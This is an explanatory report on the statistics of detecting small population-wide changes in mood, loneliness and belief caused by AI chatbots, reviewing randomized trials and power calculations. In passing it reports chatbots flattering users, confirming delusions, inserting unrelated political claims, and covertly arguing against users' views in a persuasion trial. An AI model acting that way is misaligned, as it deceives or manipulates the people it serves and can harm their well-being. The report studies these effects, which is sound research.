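# Measuring Small Population-Wide Changes in Mood and Belief Caused by AI Chatbots

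## What counts as a change in mood or belief across a population

People use AI chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, for work and homework, and also for company, marriage advice and political argument. Most public worry about their psychological effects concerns individuals, such as the users in 2025 news stories whose delusions grew over long conversations. The effect can also be an aggregate shift, which is a change in the average, spread or extremes of a mood or belief measure across a whole population. An aggregate shift can be large in total but far too small for any one user to notice.

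A very large number of people use AI chatbots, but how this affects them is not well understood. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, and Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, puts the February figure at a little over 900 million. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behavior, found that little is clear about how chatbots behave at the scale of hundreds of millions of people, and even less about how they affect beliefs and mental health. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a young literature that records both harms and benefits, with small samples and almost no long-term studies.

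Suppose that every user's score on a measure of well-being falls by 0.03 standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much people's scores ordinarily differ. If scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. Dividing a difference between groups by the SD gives an SD effect, which lets researchers compare studies that use different questionnaires. An effect of 0.03 SD is tiny, equal to 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 with an SD of 20 points.

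Before the fall, 6.7 percent of the population was more than 1.5 SD below the old average. After it, the share is 7.1 percent, because everyone who used to be between −1.5 and −1.47 SD has moved below that threshold. Among 1.2 billion users, the extra 0.4 percentage points are nearly 5 million people.

The calculation is an illustration, since nobody has shown that chatbots cause such a fall. It assumes that scores are normally distributed and that everyone's score falls by the same amount. Each of the 5 million people was already close to the line and moved only 0.03 SD. The count matters to the extent that bad outcomes become more common as scores drop.

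Some evidence supports this view of populations. Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, compared samples of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. Populations with higher averages also had a larger share of people at the extreme, with correlations of 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.97 for alcohol intake. *Public mental health from an international perspective*, a review, reports that the same data linked a drop in average drinking of only 15 ml a week to considerably less problem drinking. Depressed mood shows a similar pattern across European populations. But these comparisons between places can't prove that a new influence would shift everyone equally. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, doubted that shifting the whole curve was the best strategy against obesity. Symptoms also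 often fit a normal curve poorly. On depression questionnaires, the most common score tends to be zero, with a long tail of people who are doing badly.

### Mood, well-being, loneliness and belief

Momentary mood is how someone feels right now. Researchers measure how a conversation changes it by asking people just before and just after. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants whose conversations were about personal matters marked an affect grid before and after each one. The grid is a square with one axis for how pleasant they felt and another for how aroused. The distance between the two marks is the change in mood over the conversation.

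Lasting well-being has to be measured over a longer period, and the standard short instrument is the WHO-5, the World Health Organization's five-item index. In the version that WHO (2024) publishes, respondents rate how much of the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how much of it their daily life was full of things that interested them. Each answer scores 0 to 5, and the sum is multiplied by four to give a score between 0 and 100. A score below 50 suggests poor well-being and is a reason to look further. One person's score can move only in steps of four points, which is too coarse to show the 0.6-point shift in the worked example. In a large survey, that shift would be equivalent to about one respondent in seven answering one item one step lower.

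Kirk and colleagues measured symptoms with the PHQ-GAD-4, also known as the PHQ-4. It has two items on depression and two on anxiety, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), according to Kliem, Lohmann and colleagues (2025) in *Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index*. In their representative sample of 2,515 people in Germany, WHO-5 scores were comparable between men and women and across ages. Tests of whether the scores are comparable between cultures have had mixed results, which is a problem for anyone pooling answers from a worldwide user base.

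Loneliness is the feeling of lacking company, which is different from having few contacts. The usual measure is the UCLA loneliness scale, which comes in several lengths. Kliem and colleagues used three items, for a total between 0 and 12, while Kirk and colleagues used eight and added the Lubben-6, a six-item scale of social connectedness. When Kirk and colleagues analysed all 23 of their well-being, symptom and social items together, they found two groups, emotional health and social health. The correlation between the two was only 0.39, so a chatbot could plausibly change one without changing the other.

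Beliefs concern what is true, and attitudes concern what someone is for or against. Researchers often measure an attitude by asking people to rate their support for a policy on a slider from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation about it. Answers to a single question are noisy because they depend heavily on its wording, so researchers often average the answers to several questions about the same belief. To measure whether people think AI is conscious, Kirk and colleagues combined a direct question with four more specific ones, such as whether AI assistants feel upset when someone insults them.

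These distinctions matter in practice because the same trial can show a benefit on one outcome and no effect on another. Kirk and colleagues altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, chatty about itself and invested in the user. People felt 2.5 points more positive right after a conversation with the warmer versions than with the colder ones, but after a month the difference in emotional health was 0.00 SD. Belief in AI consciousness was almost 5 points higher with the warmer versions, though this effect did not appear among people who had talked with the AI only once.

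The 95 percent confidence interval around that 0.00 runs from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so the result is also consistent with a fall of 0.03 SD, the change that put nearly 5 million people below the line.

All of these scales rely on self-report. As a check, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend some of their own time at the end saying goodbye to their AI, and 44 percent did. Those who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness about the conversations ending.

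### Three causal questions

"Do chatbots make people lonelier?" is at least three questions, and people often cite evidence on one as an answer to another.

**The effect of having a chatbot at all** is measured by comparing people who have access with similar people who don't. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial in which some university students got a well-being app called Flourish and a control group did not. Loneliness fell slightly faster over the semester among students with the app (a standardized coefficient of −0.03). It also fell in the control group, presumably because students make friends as term goes on. Without that group, researchers would have attributed the whole decline to the app. Because Flourish was built to improve well-being, the result is weak evidence about a general assistant that someone uses mostly for spreadsheets.

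Some trials measure **the effect of one version against another**. Everyone gets a chatbot, and chance decides which model, personality or feature they get. The trial by Kirk and colleagues compared five versions, from coldest to warmest. Companies face the same question whenever a model changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it for being too flattering. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about South African politics into unrelated answers. A null result in such a comparison doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because two versions could each lower well-being by 0.1 SD relative to no chatbot, and the difference between them would be zero.

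A change across a population can mean **the total effect on society**, including people who never use a chatbot. If a user confides in a chatbot instead of calling her friend, the friend may become lonelier without ever using one. Beliefs can also spread to non-users through conversation. Statisticians call it interference when one person's assignment affects another person's outcome. Interference biases a simple comparison of users with non-users. If users lose 0.03 SD of well-being and the friends who serve as the control group lose 0.02 SD, the comparison shows a loss of only 0.01 SD, although both groups lost more than that.

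To measure the total effect, researchers would have to compare whole communities. They would randomly choose which schools, towns or regions got chatbots first, and survey everyone there, including people who don't use them. This is hard to arrange because chatbots are already available nearly everywhere, but it is the comparison closest to what people usually mean when they ask how chatbots affect society.

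### Confounding and random assignment

A simple approach is to compare heavy users with light ones. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice. Among those who kept using them, more intense interaction was associated with lower well-being at the second survey, even after adjusting for well-being at the first (coefficient −0.11, interval −0.20 to −0.03). Time spent with other people in person accounted for a small additional part of the association.

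Heavier chatbot use and lower well-being can occur together without one causing the other. Suppose someone's relationship breaks down between the two surveys. He talks to the chatbot more because he is alone in the evenings, and he feels worse because the relationship is over. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the exposure (chatbot use) and the outcome (well-being). It can create an association that the exposure did not cause, or distort one that it did. Adjusting for earlier well-being removes part of the problem, but it can't account for a breakup that nobody recorded.

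When people are randomly assigned to get the chatbot or not, the groups differ only by chance in breakups, temperament, income and everything nobody measured, and chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. A later difference larger than chance would produce is then evidence of an effect. That inference holds only for comparisons between randomly assigned groups. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned chatbot versions and conversation topics, but not whether a participant joined the month-long study or a second study with a single conversation. People willing to commit to a month of daily sessions may differ from people who aren't, and the researchers label comparisons between the two studies as non-causal. Dropouts can also bias a comparison if more people leave one group than another (differential attrition). In the month-long study, 91 percent of those who started treatment finished,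 with no such imbalance between versions.

Participants also don't always follow their assignment. Some who receive an app never open it, and some in the control group find a chatbot on their own. Dropping them from the analysis would reintroduce confounding, because people who keep using an app differ from those who give up. Researchers usually estimate the intent-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, regardless of what people actually received or used. The Flourish trial did this and kept every participant in the analysis, however much they used the app.

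An intent-to-treat effect answers the question "what does offering this do?" To learn what using it does, researchers estimate a complier effect, the effect on people whose exposure the assignment actually changed:

complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ difference in the share exposed

If 60 percent of the people offered a chatbot use it, and 10 percent of the control group use one anyway, the offer has changed exposure for 50 percent. If the intent-to-treat effect is −0.03 SD, the complier effect is −0.03 ÷ 0.5, or −0.06 SD. The division is valid only if the offer affects well-being through use alone and drives nobody away from chatbots. The estimate describes only compliers, the people who use a chatbot when offered one and otherwise don't. It excludes devoted users who would have found one regardless, and they may be the people of most concern.

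### When the average stays the same

Most trials report a difference in averages, but a distribution can change while its average stays the same. For example, the spread widens if some users do better and others worse. If the SD of a normal distribution grows by 3 percent around an unchanged average, the share of people below the old −1.5 SD line rises from 6.7 to about 7.3 percent. Among 1.2 billion users, that puts some 7 million more people below the line, a larger increase than in the uniform shift.

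The change may also be concentrated in a small group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At today's user numbers, that rate would mean 1.8 million people. If each of them lost a full SD of well-being, the average across all users would drop by 0.0015 SD, too little for any ordinary trial to detect. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for "reality distortion", such as confirming a user's delusion, in roughly 1 in 1,300. The figure doesn't show how many people were affected or whether any harm occurred, but it suggests that some of the worst effects, if they occur, will be rare.

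Kirk and colleagues looked for such a group in their own trial. They sorted participants by how much their liking for the AI, and their sadness when the week's conversations ended, changed over the month. In 23 percent of participants, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers read as a sign of dependency forming. This pattern was more common with the warmer versions, by about one extra case for every 23 people, even though average emotional health was the same. The evidence is moderate (one-sided p = 0.025), and the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis.

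To avoid being misled by averages, studies can also compare the spread of scores and the share of people below a cut-off chosen in advance, and can name the vulnerable groups before looking at the data. Even comparing full distributions can miss changes. If a chatbot makes some lonely people less lonely and isolates an equal number of contented ones, the two may trade places on the scale, leaving the chatbot group's distribution identical to the control group's. With scores from before the trial, researchers can check separately what happened to people who started out lonely and people who didn't.

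## How large a study must be to detect a small effect

Random assignment still leaves chance differences between groups, since one will happen to include more people who had a bad week. A study can detect an effect only if it is large compared with these differences, and halving their typical size takes four times as many people. So a trial of several hundred people, or even a few thousand, is normally too small to detect a change of 0.03 standard deviations, which could matter a great deal among a billion users.

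### The formula for two groups

Suppose researchers put n people in each of two groups and compare their average well-being, measured in SDs. Each group's average has a variance of 1/n around the true average, so the difference between the two has a variance of 2/n. The square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate:

standard error = √(2 ÷ n)

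By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. In a two-sided test, which looks for changes in either direction, the estimate must be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the study would detect it only about half the time, because estimates fall below the true effect as often as above it. For the study to detect it 80 percent of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The probability of detecting an effect is the study's power, and the smallest effect it can detect with 80 percent power is its minimum detectable effect.

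Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) and solving for n gives

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

Two trials illustrate the range of effect sizes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. They planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, but loneliness fell by 0.10 SD. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on universal basic income, which moved those views by 0.034 SD.

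| True effect (SD) | People needed per group | Where the effect comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | What Zhao and colleagues planned to detect |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | What Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | What Velez and colleagues found |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | The fall that would put nearly 5 million more users below a low threshold |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | |
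| 0.0015 | 7 million | 0.15 percent of users each losing a full SD |

Detecting an effect one tenth the size takes 100 times as many people and 100 times as much money. Zhao and colleagues paid about $102 to each participant who gave up AI for the full two weeks and answered every survey, and about $28 to each one in the control group, who gave it up for a day. At those rates, payments alone for a trial with 17,400 people per group would cost about $2.3 million.

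The groups don't have to be the same size. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a network of economists who run randomized trials, has a more general formula, in which an even split is the most efficient unless one group costs more per person. Under the guide's rule, a study with Zhao and colleagues' prices would have nearly two people in the control group for every one who gives up AI. A company that keeps a small holdout on an old model has an almost unlimited comparison group, so nearly all the chance error comes from the holdout. The holdout then needs only half the number in the table, or about 8,700 people for an effect of 0.03 SD, as long as all of them answer the survey.

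### Baseline measurements and CUPED

Most differences between people in a trial existed before it began. Someone who was lonely in January will probably be lonely in February, with or without a chatbot. If researchers measure everyone beforehand, they can subtract the part of each later score that the earlier one predicted. When the earlier measurements explain a share R² of the variance in later scores, only the remaining share acts as noise:

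people per group = 15.7 × (1 − R²) ÷ d²

With a correlation of 0.7 between scores before and after, R² is 0.49 and the study needs about half as many people. With a correlation of 0.9, it needs about a fifth as many.

Technology companies make the same correction in their A/B tests, the randomized experiments in which they compare versions of a product. Their usual method is CUPED, short for "Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data", which Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced at Microsoft. It adjusts each group's average for any head start the group happened to have:

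adjusted average = later average − θ × (group's earlier average − everyone's earlier average)

The number θ is the covariance of the earlier and later scores divided by the variance of the earlier ones. Suppose scores on both surveys have an SD of 1 and a correlation of 0.7, so θ is 0.7, and users who got a new model started out 0.02 SD happier than average. CUPED subtracts 0.014 SD from their later average, the part of that head start that would probably have lasted anyway. Random assignment makes the expected head start zero, so the correction removes noise without biasing the estimate. *Zero to Hero* (2021), a paper on experiments in which only some users ever encounter the change, gives the fraction by which variance falls as the squared correlation, which is the R² above.

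CUPED can occasionally make an estimate less precise. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1 percent of experiments at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The version used there applies one θ to everyone, which can fail when the treatment changes how earlier scores relate to later ones. Estimating θ separately in each group avoids the problem. *From Augmentation to Decomposition* (Deng, Hagar and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from averages to percentiles, so a company could look at its unhappiest tenth of users.

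It is less clear how much a company would gain in a study of mood, because the benefit depends on how well the earlier data predict the outcome (Lin 2024, *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data*). A chatbot company has long records of what its users typed and when, but these may be poor predictors of how lonely someone will feel next month, so the company would probably need a baseline survey. Data collected during the experiment often predict better, and Lin obtained substantial further gains with them at the online marketplace Etsy, but they can introduce bias. If a new model makes people chat for longer, and longer chats make them lonelier, adjusting for chat time would remove the effect the company wanted to measure.

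Good baseline data made the persuasion trial much more precise. At the end, 1,154 people who had used the persuasive chatbot and 1,412 who had used an ordinary one answered the questions. Without covariates, the standard error would have been √(1 ÷ 1,154 + 1 ÷ 1,412), or about 0.040 SD. This matches the standard error in an earlier pilot on the same platform, which had 2,504 respondents and used no covariates. The main trial's standard error was only 0.018. The square of 0.018 ÷ 0.040 is about 0.2, so the covariates explained roughly four fifths of the variance, assuming that the three-question index had an SD of 1. The most useful covariates were presumably six earlier measurements of each person's views on basic income. Without covariates, Velez and colleagues would have needed about 6,200 people per group to get the same precision.

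Even so, the trial's minimum detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.018, or about 0.05 SD. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a two-sided test would have detected it a little less than half the time. Velez and colleagues had preregistered a one-sided test, which counts only movement toward the chatbot's side and raises the chance to about 60 percent. Researchers studying mood shouldn't assume an R² of 0.8, because opinions on a policy tend to be fairly stable over a few months, whereas how cheerful someone feels varies a lot from one fortnight to the next.

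### What raises the number

The formula assumes that everyone in one group gets the treatment and nobody in the other does. If assignment changes exposure for only half the participants, the intent-to-treat effect is half as large, so the study needs four times as many people. In general, the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in exposure. In the persuasion trial, assignment raised the share of people who encountered the chatbot's arguments by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 SD. Detecting an effect of that size with everyone in the treatment group exposed would require 3,400 people per group before any adjustment for covariates. With a 51-point difference in exposure, it requires about 13,000 per group. If only a third of participants had encountered the arguments, it would have required about 31,000.

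Assigning whole communities, as researchers would have to do to measure the total effect on society, is more expensive still. People in the same school or town resemble each other, so the fiftieth pupil from a school adds less information than the first pupil from a new one. The intracluster correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between communities, and the required sample grows by a factor of

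1 + (people per community − 1) × intracluster correlation

With 50 people per community and a correlation of 0.07 between people in the same community, an example J-PAL uses, clustering multiplies the required sample by more than four. To detect an effect of 0.03 SD, researchers would then need about 77,000 people in about 1,550 communities per group. Surveying more people in each community soon stops helping, because the differences between communities remain. Even with a correlation of only 0.01, the study would need at least 174 communities per group, however many residents it surveyed, unless baseline data explained some of those differences.

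Dropout reduces the sample, but this is easy to plan for. If researchers expect a fifth of participants to leave, they can recruit a quarter more. Differential attrition is harder to deal with, because a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. *Asymdystopia* (Deke, Wei and Kautz, 2017), a report for the US Department of Education, points out that this problem gets worse as studies become more sensitive. If the true effect is zero, a bias of 0.03 SD raises the chance of a falsely significant result from 5 to about 7 percent in a study designed to detect 0.20 SD. In a study designed to detect 0.03 SD, the same bias raises it to 80 percent, because the study detects the bias as reliably as it would a real effect of that size. The report uses a rule from US evidence reviews that allows a bias of up to a fifth of the smallest effect that matters, which is 0.006 SD for an effect of 0.03 SD.

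Few trials will be that clean. In the persuasion trial, 81 percent of each group answered the final survey. In the deactivation trial, 86 percent of those who gave up AI for two weeks finished, compared with 74 percent of the control group. Suppose the people who finished only because they were in the two-week group were 0.3 SD less lonely than the other finishers, in ways their earlier answers didn't predict. That alone would make the two-week group look about 0.04 SD less lonely. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to account for dropout and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics they measured.

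Measuring many outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. With ten unrelated outcomes and no true effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 40 percent. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of outcomes, which for ten outcomes raises the required sample by about 70 percent. Zhao and colleagues used a milder correction for most of their outcomes but none for loneliness and emotional state, which they had registered as separate hypotheses. That choice was reasonable, but it affected whether the loneliness result counted as significant. Its p-value was 0.028, and splitting the 5 percent between those two outcomes would have set the threshold at 0.025.

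### Rare harms and changes at the extremes

Researchers need the fewest people to detect a uniform shift when they compare averages. To detect the fall of 0.03 SD by comparing only the shares of people below the −1.5 SD line, they would need about 64,000 people per group, almost four times as many as for the averages, because recording only which side of the line people fall on discards most of the information in their scores. A change in spread can be easier to detect. If scores are normally distributed, about 9,000 people per group are enough to detect a 3 percent increase in the SD. Questionnaires on which most people score near zero would need a different calculation.

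Some harms, such as a psychiatric crisis, are rare events that either happen to someone or don't. Suppose that such an event affects 1 user in 1,000 and a chatbot makes it 10 percent more common. With 1.6 million people in each group, the control group would have about 1,600 cases and the chatbot group about 160 more. These counts vary by chance, and the standard error of the difference between them is about the square root of the total number of cases, or 58. The 160 extra cases are therefore about 2.8 standard errors, just enough for 80 percent power. With 100,000 people per group, there would be about 100 cases against 110, a difference that chance alone often produces.

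The required sample size depends heavily on the size of the increase. If the chatbot doubled the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a study would need about 23,500 people per group. Baseline data reduce the required sample much less than they do with questionnaires, because rare events are hard to predict. Surveys are also poorly suited to measuring these harms, because people in crisis may be the least likely to answer. Medical records or a platform's own telemetry can cover millions of people, if they record the harm.

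### A precedent from advertising

Advertisers have struggled with the same statistical problem for years. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on ads. The typical campaign it describes costs 14 cents per person and has to raise purchases by 35 cents per person to earn a 25 percent return. Over the same period, customers spend $7 on average, with an SD of $75 because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The effect needed for that return is therefore only 0.0047 SD.

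With 2 million people split evenly, an experiment using a one-sided test would detect this effect about 95 percent of the time. With 200,000 people, it would detect the effect only 26 percent of the time. These figures are for showing that the ads had any effect at all, not for measuring whether they were profitable. The published version of *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical firm couldn't tell a campaign that lost much of the money spent on it from one that made a large profit.

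The financial firms in these six experiments wanted people to open accounts, and roughly 1 in 1,000 did. In five of the experiments, about 0.75 to 1.1 million people each saw the ads, and the firms could estimate the effect on sign-ups only to within 8 to 18 percent either way. A 10 percent rise in an equally rare harm would be about as hard to detect as a 10 percent rise in sign-ups.

Small effects on well-being are easier to detect than small effects on sales, because a questionnaire score has a maximum, so a few people can't dominate the average. But well-being data are harder to collect, because a chatbot company has to persuade its users to fill in a survey, whereas a retailer records every purchase automatically.

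The advertising results also show why small effects are hard to measure without random assignment. In the typical campaign, seeing the ads explained about 0.0005 percent of the variation in sales, so almost any overlooked difference between people who saw them and people who didn't could outweigh the effect. An effect of 0.03 SD on well-being explains about 0.02 percent of the variation between people. That is some 40 times more, but confounding could still easily hide or mimic it, and adding respondents wouldn't remove the bias.

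### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Lewis and Rao remark that when a weak test finds an effect, the estimate is usually too large. Only a large estimate can be statistically significant in a noisy study, so the study can detect a small effect only by overestimating it.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calculates how much statistically significant estimates exaggerate the true effect at different levels of power. With 80 percent power, they average 1.12 times the true effect, which is harmless. The exaggeration becomes serious below 50 percent power. When the true effect equals one standard error, power is only 17 percent and significant estimates average about 2.5 times the true effect. Below 10 percent power, a sizeable share of significant estimates also have the wrong sign.

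One example is a study of 2,972 people which found that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter. Known influences on the sex of babies are mostly around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a statistically significant result from this study would exaggerate it 25-fold on average and would have the wrong sign about 40 percent of the time. A sample of nearly 3,000 people is therefore close to useless for detecting an effect that small.

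The deactivation trial was much better able to detect a small effect. Its estimate of −0.099 SD and p-value of 0.028 imply a standard error of about 0.045, assuming a two-sided test. This is far more precise than the planned 0.3 SD suggests, because Zhao and colleagues surveyed people repeatedly and adjusted for their baseline answers. Still, a result had to be at least 0.088 SD to be significant. If giving up AI for two weeks lowers loneliness by 0.05 SD, the trial had about a 20 percent chance of a significant result, and such results would average 2.3 times the true effect. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, the chance was about 60 percent, and significant results would average only 1.3 times the true effect.

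Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, and the calculation depends entirely on the effect one assumes. Gelman has since said that he thinks such calculations have mainly "rhetorical value" and that he wouldn't use them in practice. This surprised Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, because the 2014 paper recommends doing them both before and after collecting data. Whoever is right, exaggeration comes from paying attention only to significant results, so it disappears if researchers publish every estimate and readers average them. The trial's confidence interval, from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD, is a fair summary of what it found, but the headline figure of 0.10 is more likely to be too high than too low.

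A replication with the same design would need about 1,000 people to detect an effect of 0.10 SD and about 4,000 to detect one of 0.05 SD. Gelman and Carlin advise against basing the planned effect size on a single earlier estimate, and J-PAL warns that published effects tend to be overestimates, so the larger sample is safer.

### How to read a null result

Researchers often report that a chatbot had "no significant effect", which can mean either that the effect is close to zero or that the study was too small to tell. J-PAL's *Essentials of Sample Size and Power* distinguishes "evidence of absence" from "absence of evidence". A study's confidence interval usually shows which of the two it found.

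Kirk and colleagues found an interval of −0.05 to 0.05 SD for emotional health, which makes a difference of 0.1 SD between warmer and colder chatbots, in either direction, very unlikely. The deactivation trial's follow-up survey, two weeks after the trial ended, was less precise. Among the 442 people who remained, the group that had given up AI scored 0.076 SD better on emotional state (p = 0.294), which implies an interval of about −0.07 to 0.22 SD. Neither result is statistically significant, but the second is compatible with a slight harm, no effect, or a benefit twice the size of the trial's main finding.

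An equivalence test makes this judgement formal. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect they would care about. They then run two one-sided tests to check whether the effect is below the upper margin and above the lower one. If both are significant at the 5 percent level, they conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margins. For emotional health in Kirk and colleagues' trial, that interval is about −0.04 to 0.04 SD, so the result would pass with a margin of 0.05 SD but fail with one of 0.03 SD.

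Ruling out an effect takes slightly more people than detecting one. If the true effect is zero, 80 percent power requires

people per group = 17.1 ÷ margin²

or 19,000 people per group for a margin of 0.03 SD. Baseline measurements reduce this by the same factor as before.

Sometimes a study only needs to rule out an effect in one direction. Kirk and colleagues' interval for social health, −0.02 to 0.10 SD, is fairly good evidence that the warmer versions didn't make people's social health worse by 0.03 SD or more compared with the colder ones, though it is too wide to show that they made no difference. A result can also be both statistically significant and demonstrably small. The persuasion trial's registered one-sided test found that the chatbot had moved people's views, but the trial's interval, from just below zero to 0.069 SD, makes an effect of 0.1 SD very unlikely.

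The conclusion then depends on the margin, which researchers can't derive from statistics. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention calls 0.2 SD a small effect, but J-PAL notes that it is based on laboratory experiments with undergraduates. Deke and colleagues list better benchmarks from education research, such as how much pupils normally improve in a year, the gaps between groups of pupils, and what other programmes achieve for the same money. For chatbots, researchers could compare an effect on loneliness with the gap between people who live alone and people who don't.

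The large number of users is another reason to choose a smaller margin. Among 1.2 billion people, a uniform fall of 0.01 SD would put about 1.5 million more below the −1.5 SD line. But each person's score would fall by only 0.2 points on a 100-point well-being scale with an SD of 20, and detecting that would take 157,000 people per group without baseline data. Gelman and Carlin warn that planning a study around the smallest important effect can leave it too small, because the true effect may be smaller still. This is a problem if researchers only want a significant result, but less of one if they will report the interval either way, because an interval that excludes every effect worth caring about is a useful finding. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the data, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that the result satisfies.

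## Trials that assign a chatbot or take it away

Researchers have run two kinds of randomized trial on mood and loneliness. In most, they ask recruits to talk to a chatbot regularly for days or weeks. In the other kind, called a deactivation experiment, they pay people who already use a chatbot to stop. So far, people assigned to talk to a general chatbot have usually ended up about as lonely as the comparison group, whereas ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. None of these trials was large enough to rule out a shift of 0.03 SD.

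### Warm, flattering and personalized chatbots

Most trials of assigned use compare one version of a chatbot with another. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions lifted mood by 2.5 points (interval 1.4 to 3.7), but emotional health at the end of the month showed no matching improvement. The lift also wore off over the daily ratings. Among people with a warm version, ratings of how positive they felt after a conversation fell by 0.12 points per session, or more than two points over 20 sessions. With the cold versions, the fall was a third as large and could have been chance. A trial that stopped after one conversation would have missed the decline.

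Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British policy debates. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 SD lower among those who had discussed personal matters (interval −0.11 to −0.01). This difference is twice as large as a 0.03 SD fall, but it doesn't show that the personal conversations did harm, because the policy conversations might have helped. The researchers therefore compared both groups with people in their second study, who had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Emotional health was about the same among people who had discussed personal matters (0.01 SD, interval −0.04 to 0.07) and 0.09 SD higher among those who had discussed policy. The researchers interpret this as a missed benefit rather than a harm. Discussing policy seems unlikely to improve emotional health, though a paid daily routine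 might. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so the evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the evidence for the 0.06 SD difference.

Flattery has clearer effects, at least on how people see their social lives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, recruited 1,400 American adults for a three-week trial. One group talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to affirm whatever the user thought, another to a neutral version, and a third to a version that challenged the user. A fourth group got no AI. Each AI group had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, and the researchers picked ones in which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

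People who used the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The difference is 0.20 SD, with an interval of very roughly 0.05 to 0.35, estimated from the group sizes. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their mood did not differ from that of the neutral or challenging groups. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People who used the neutral version felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by an average of 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for those who used the flattering version.

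Satisfaction was a preregistered exploratory outcome. The researchers calculated the SD from each person's average over the weeks, which smooths out week-to-week noise. This makes the SD smaller and the effect look larger than it would on a single survey. The versions also differed more than those users normally encounter. Ordinary models tend to flatter, so the researchers ran the neutral version's replies through the model a second time to remove any remaining validation. The group without AI didn't answer the weekly surveys, which asked about satisfaction, so the trial can't show whether a neutral chatbot lowers satisfaction, raises it or has no effect on it.

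Personalization seems to matter less for well-being. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had either no information about them, a memory of their earlier conversations, or a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. Repeated use had more effect than personalization on how close people felt to the AI and how competent and useful they found it, but personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, planned for 380 people per group to detect effects of 0.30 SD but got about 330, so the trial would miss small differences. It also measured attitudes to the AI more than mood. Kirk and colleagues randomized whether their chatbot remembered past conversations and found no effect of memory on emotional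 or social health after a month.

### Why heavy users were lonelier

People most often cite a randomized trial as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness, but the finding they cite did not come from the random assignment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the person liked).

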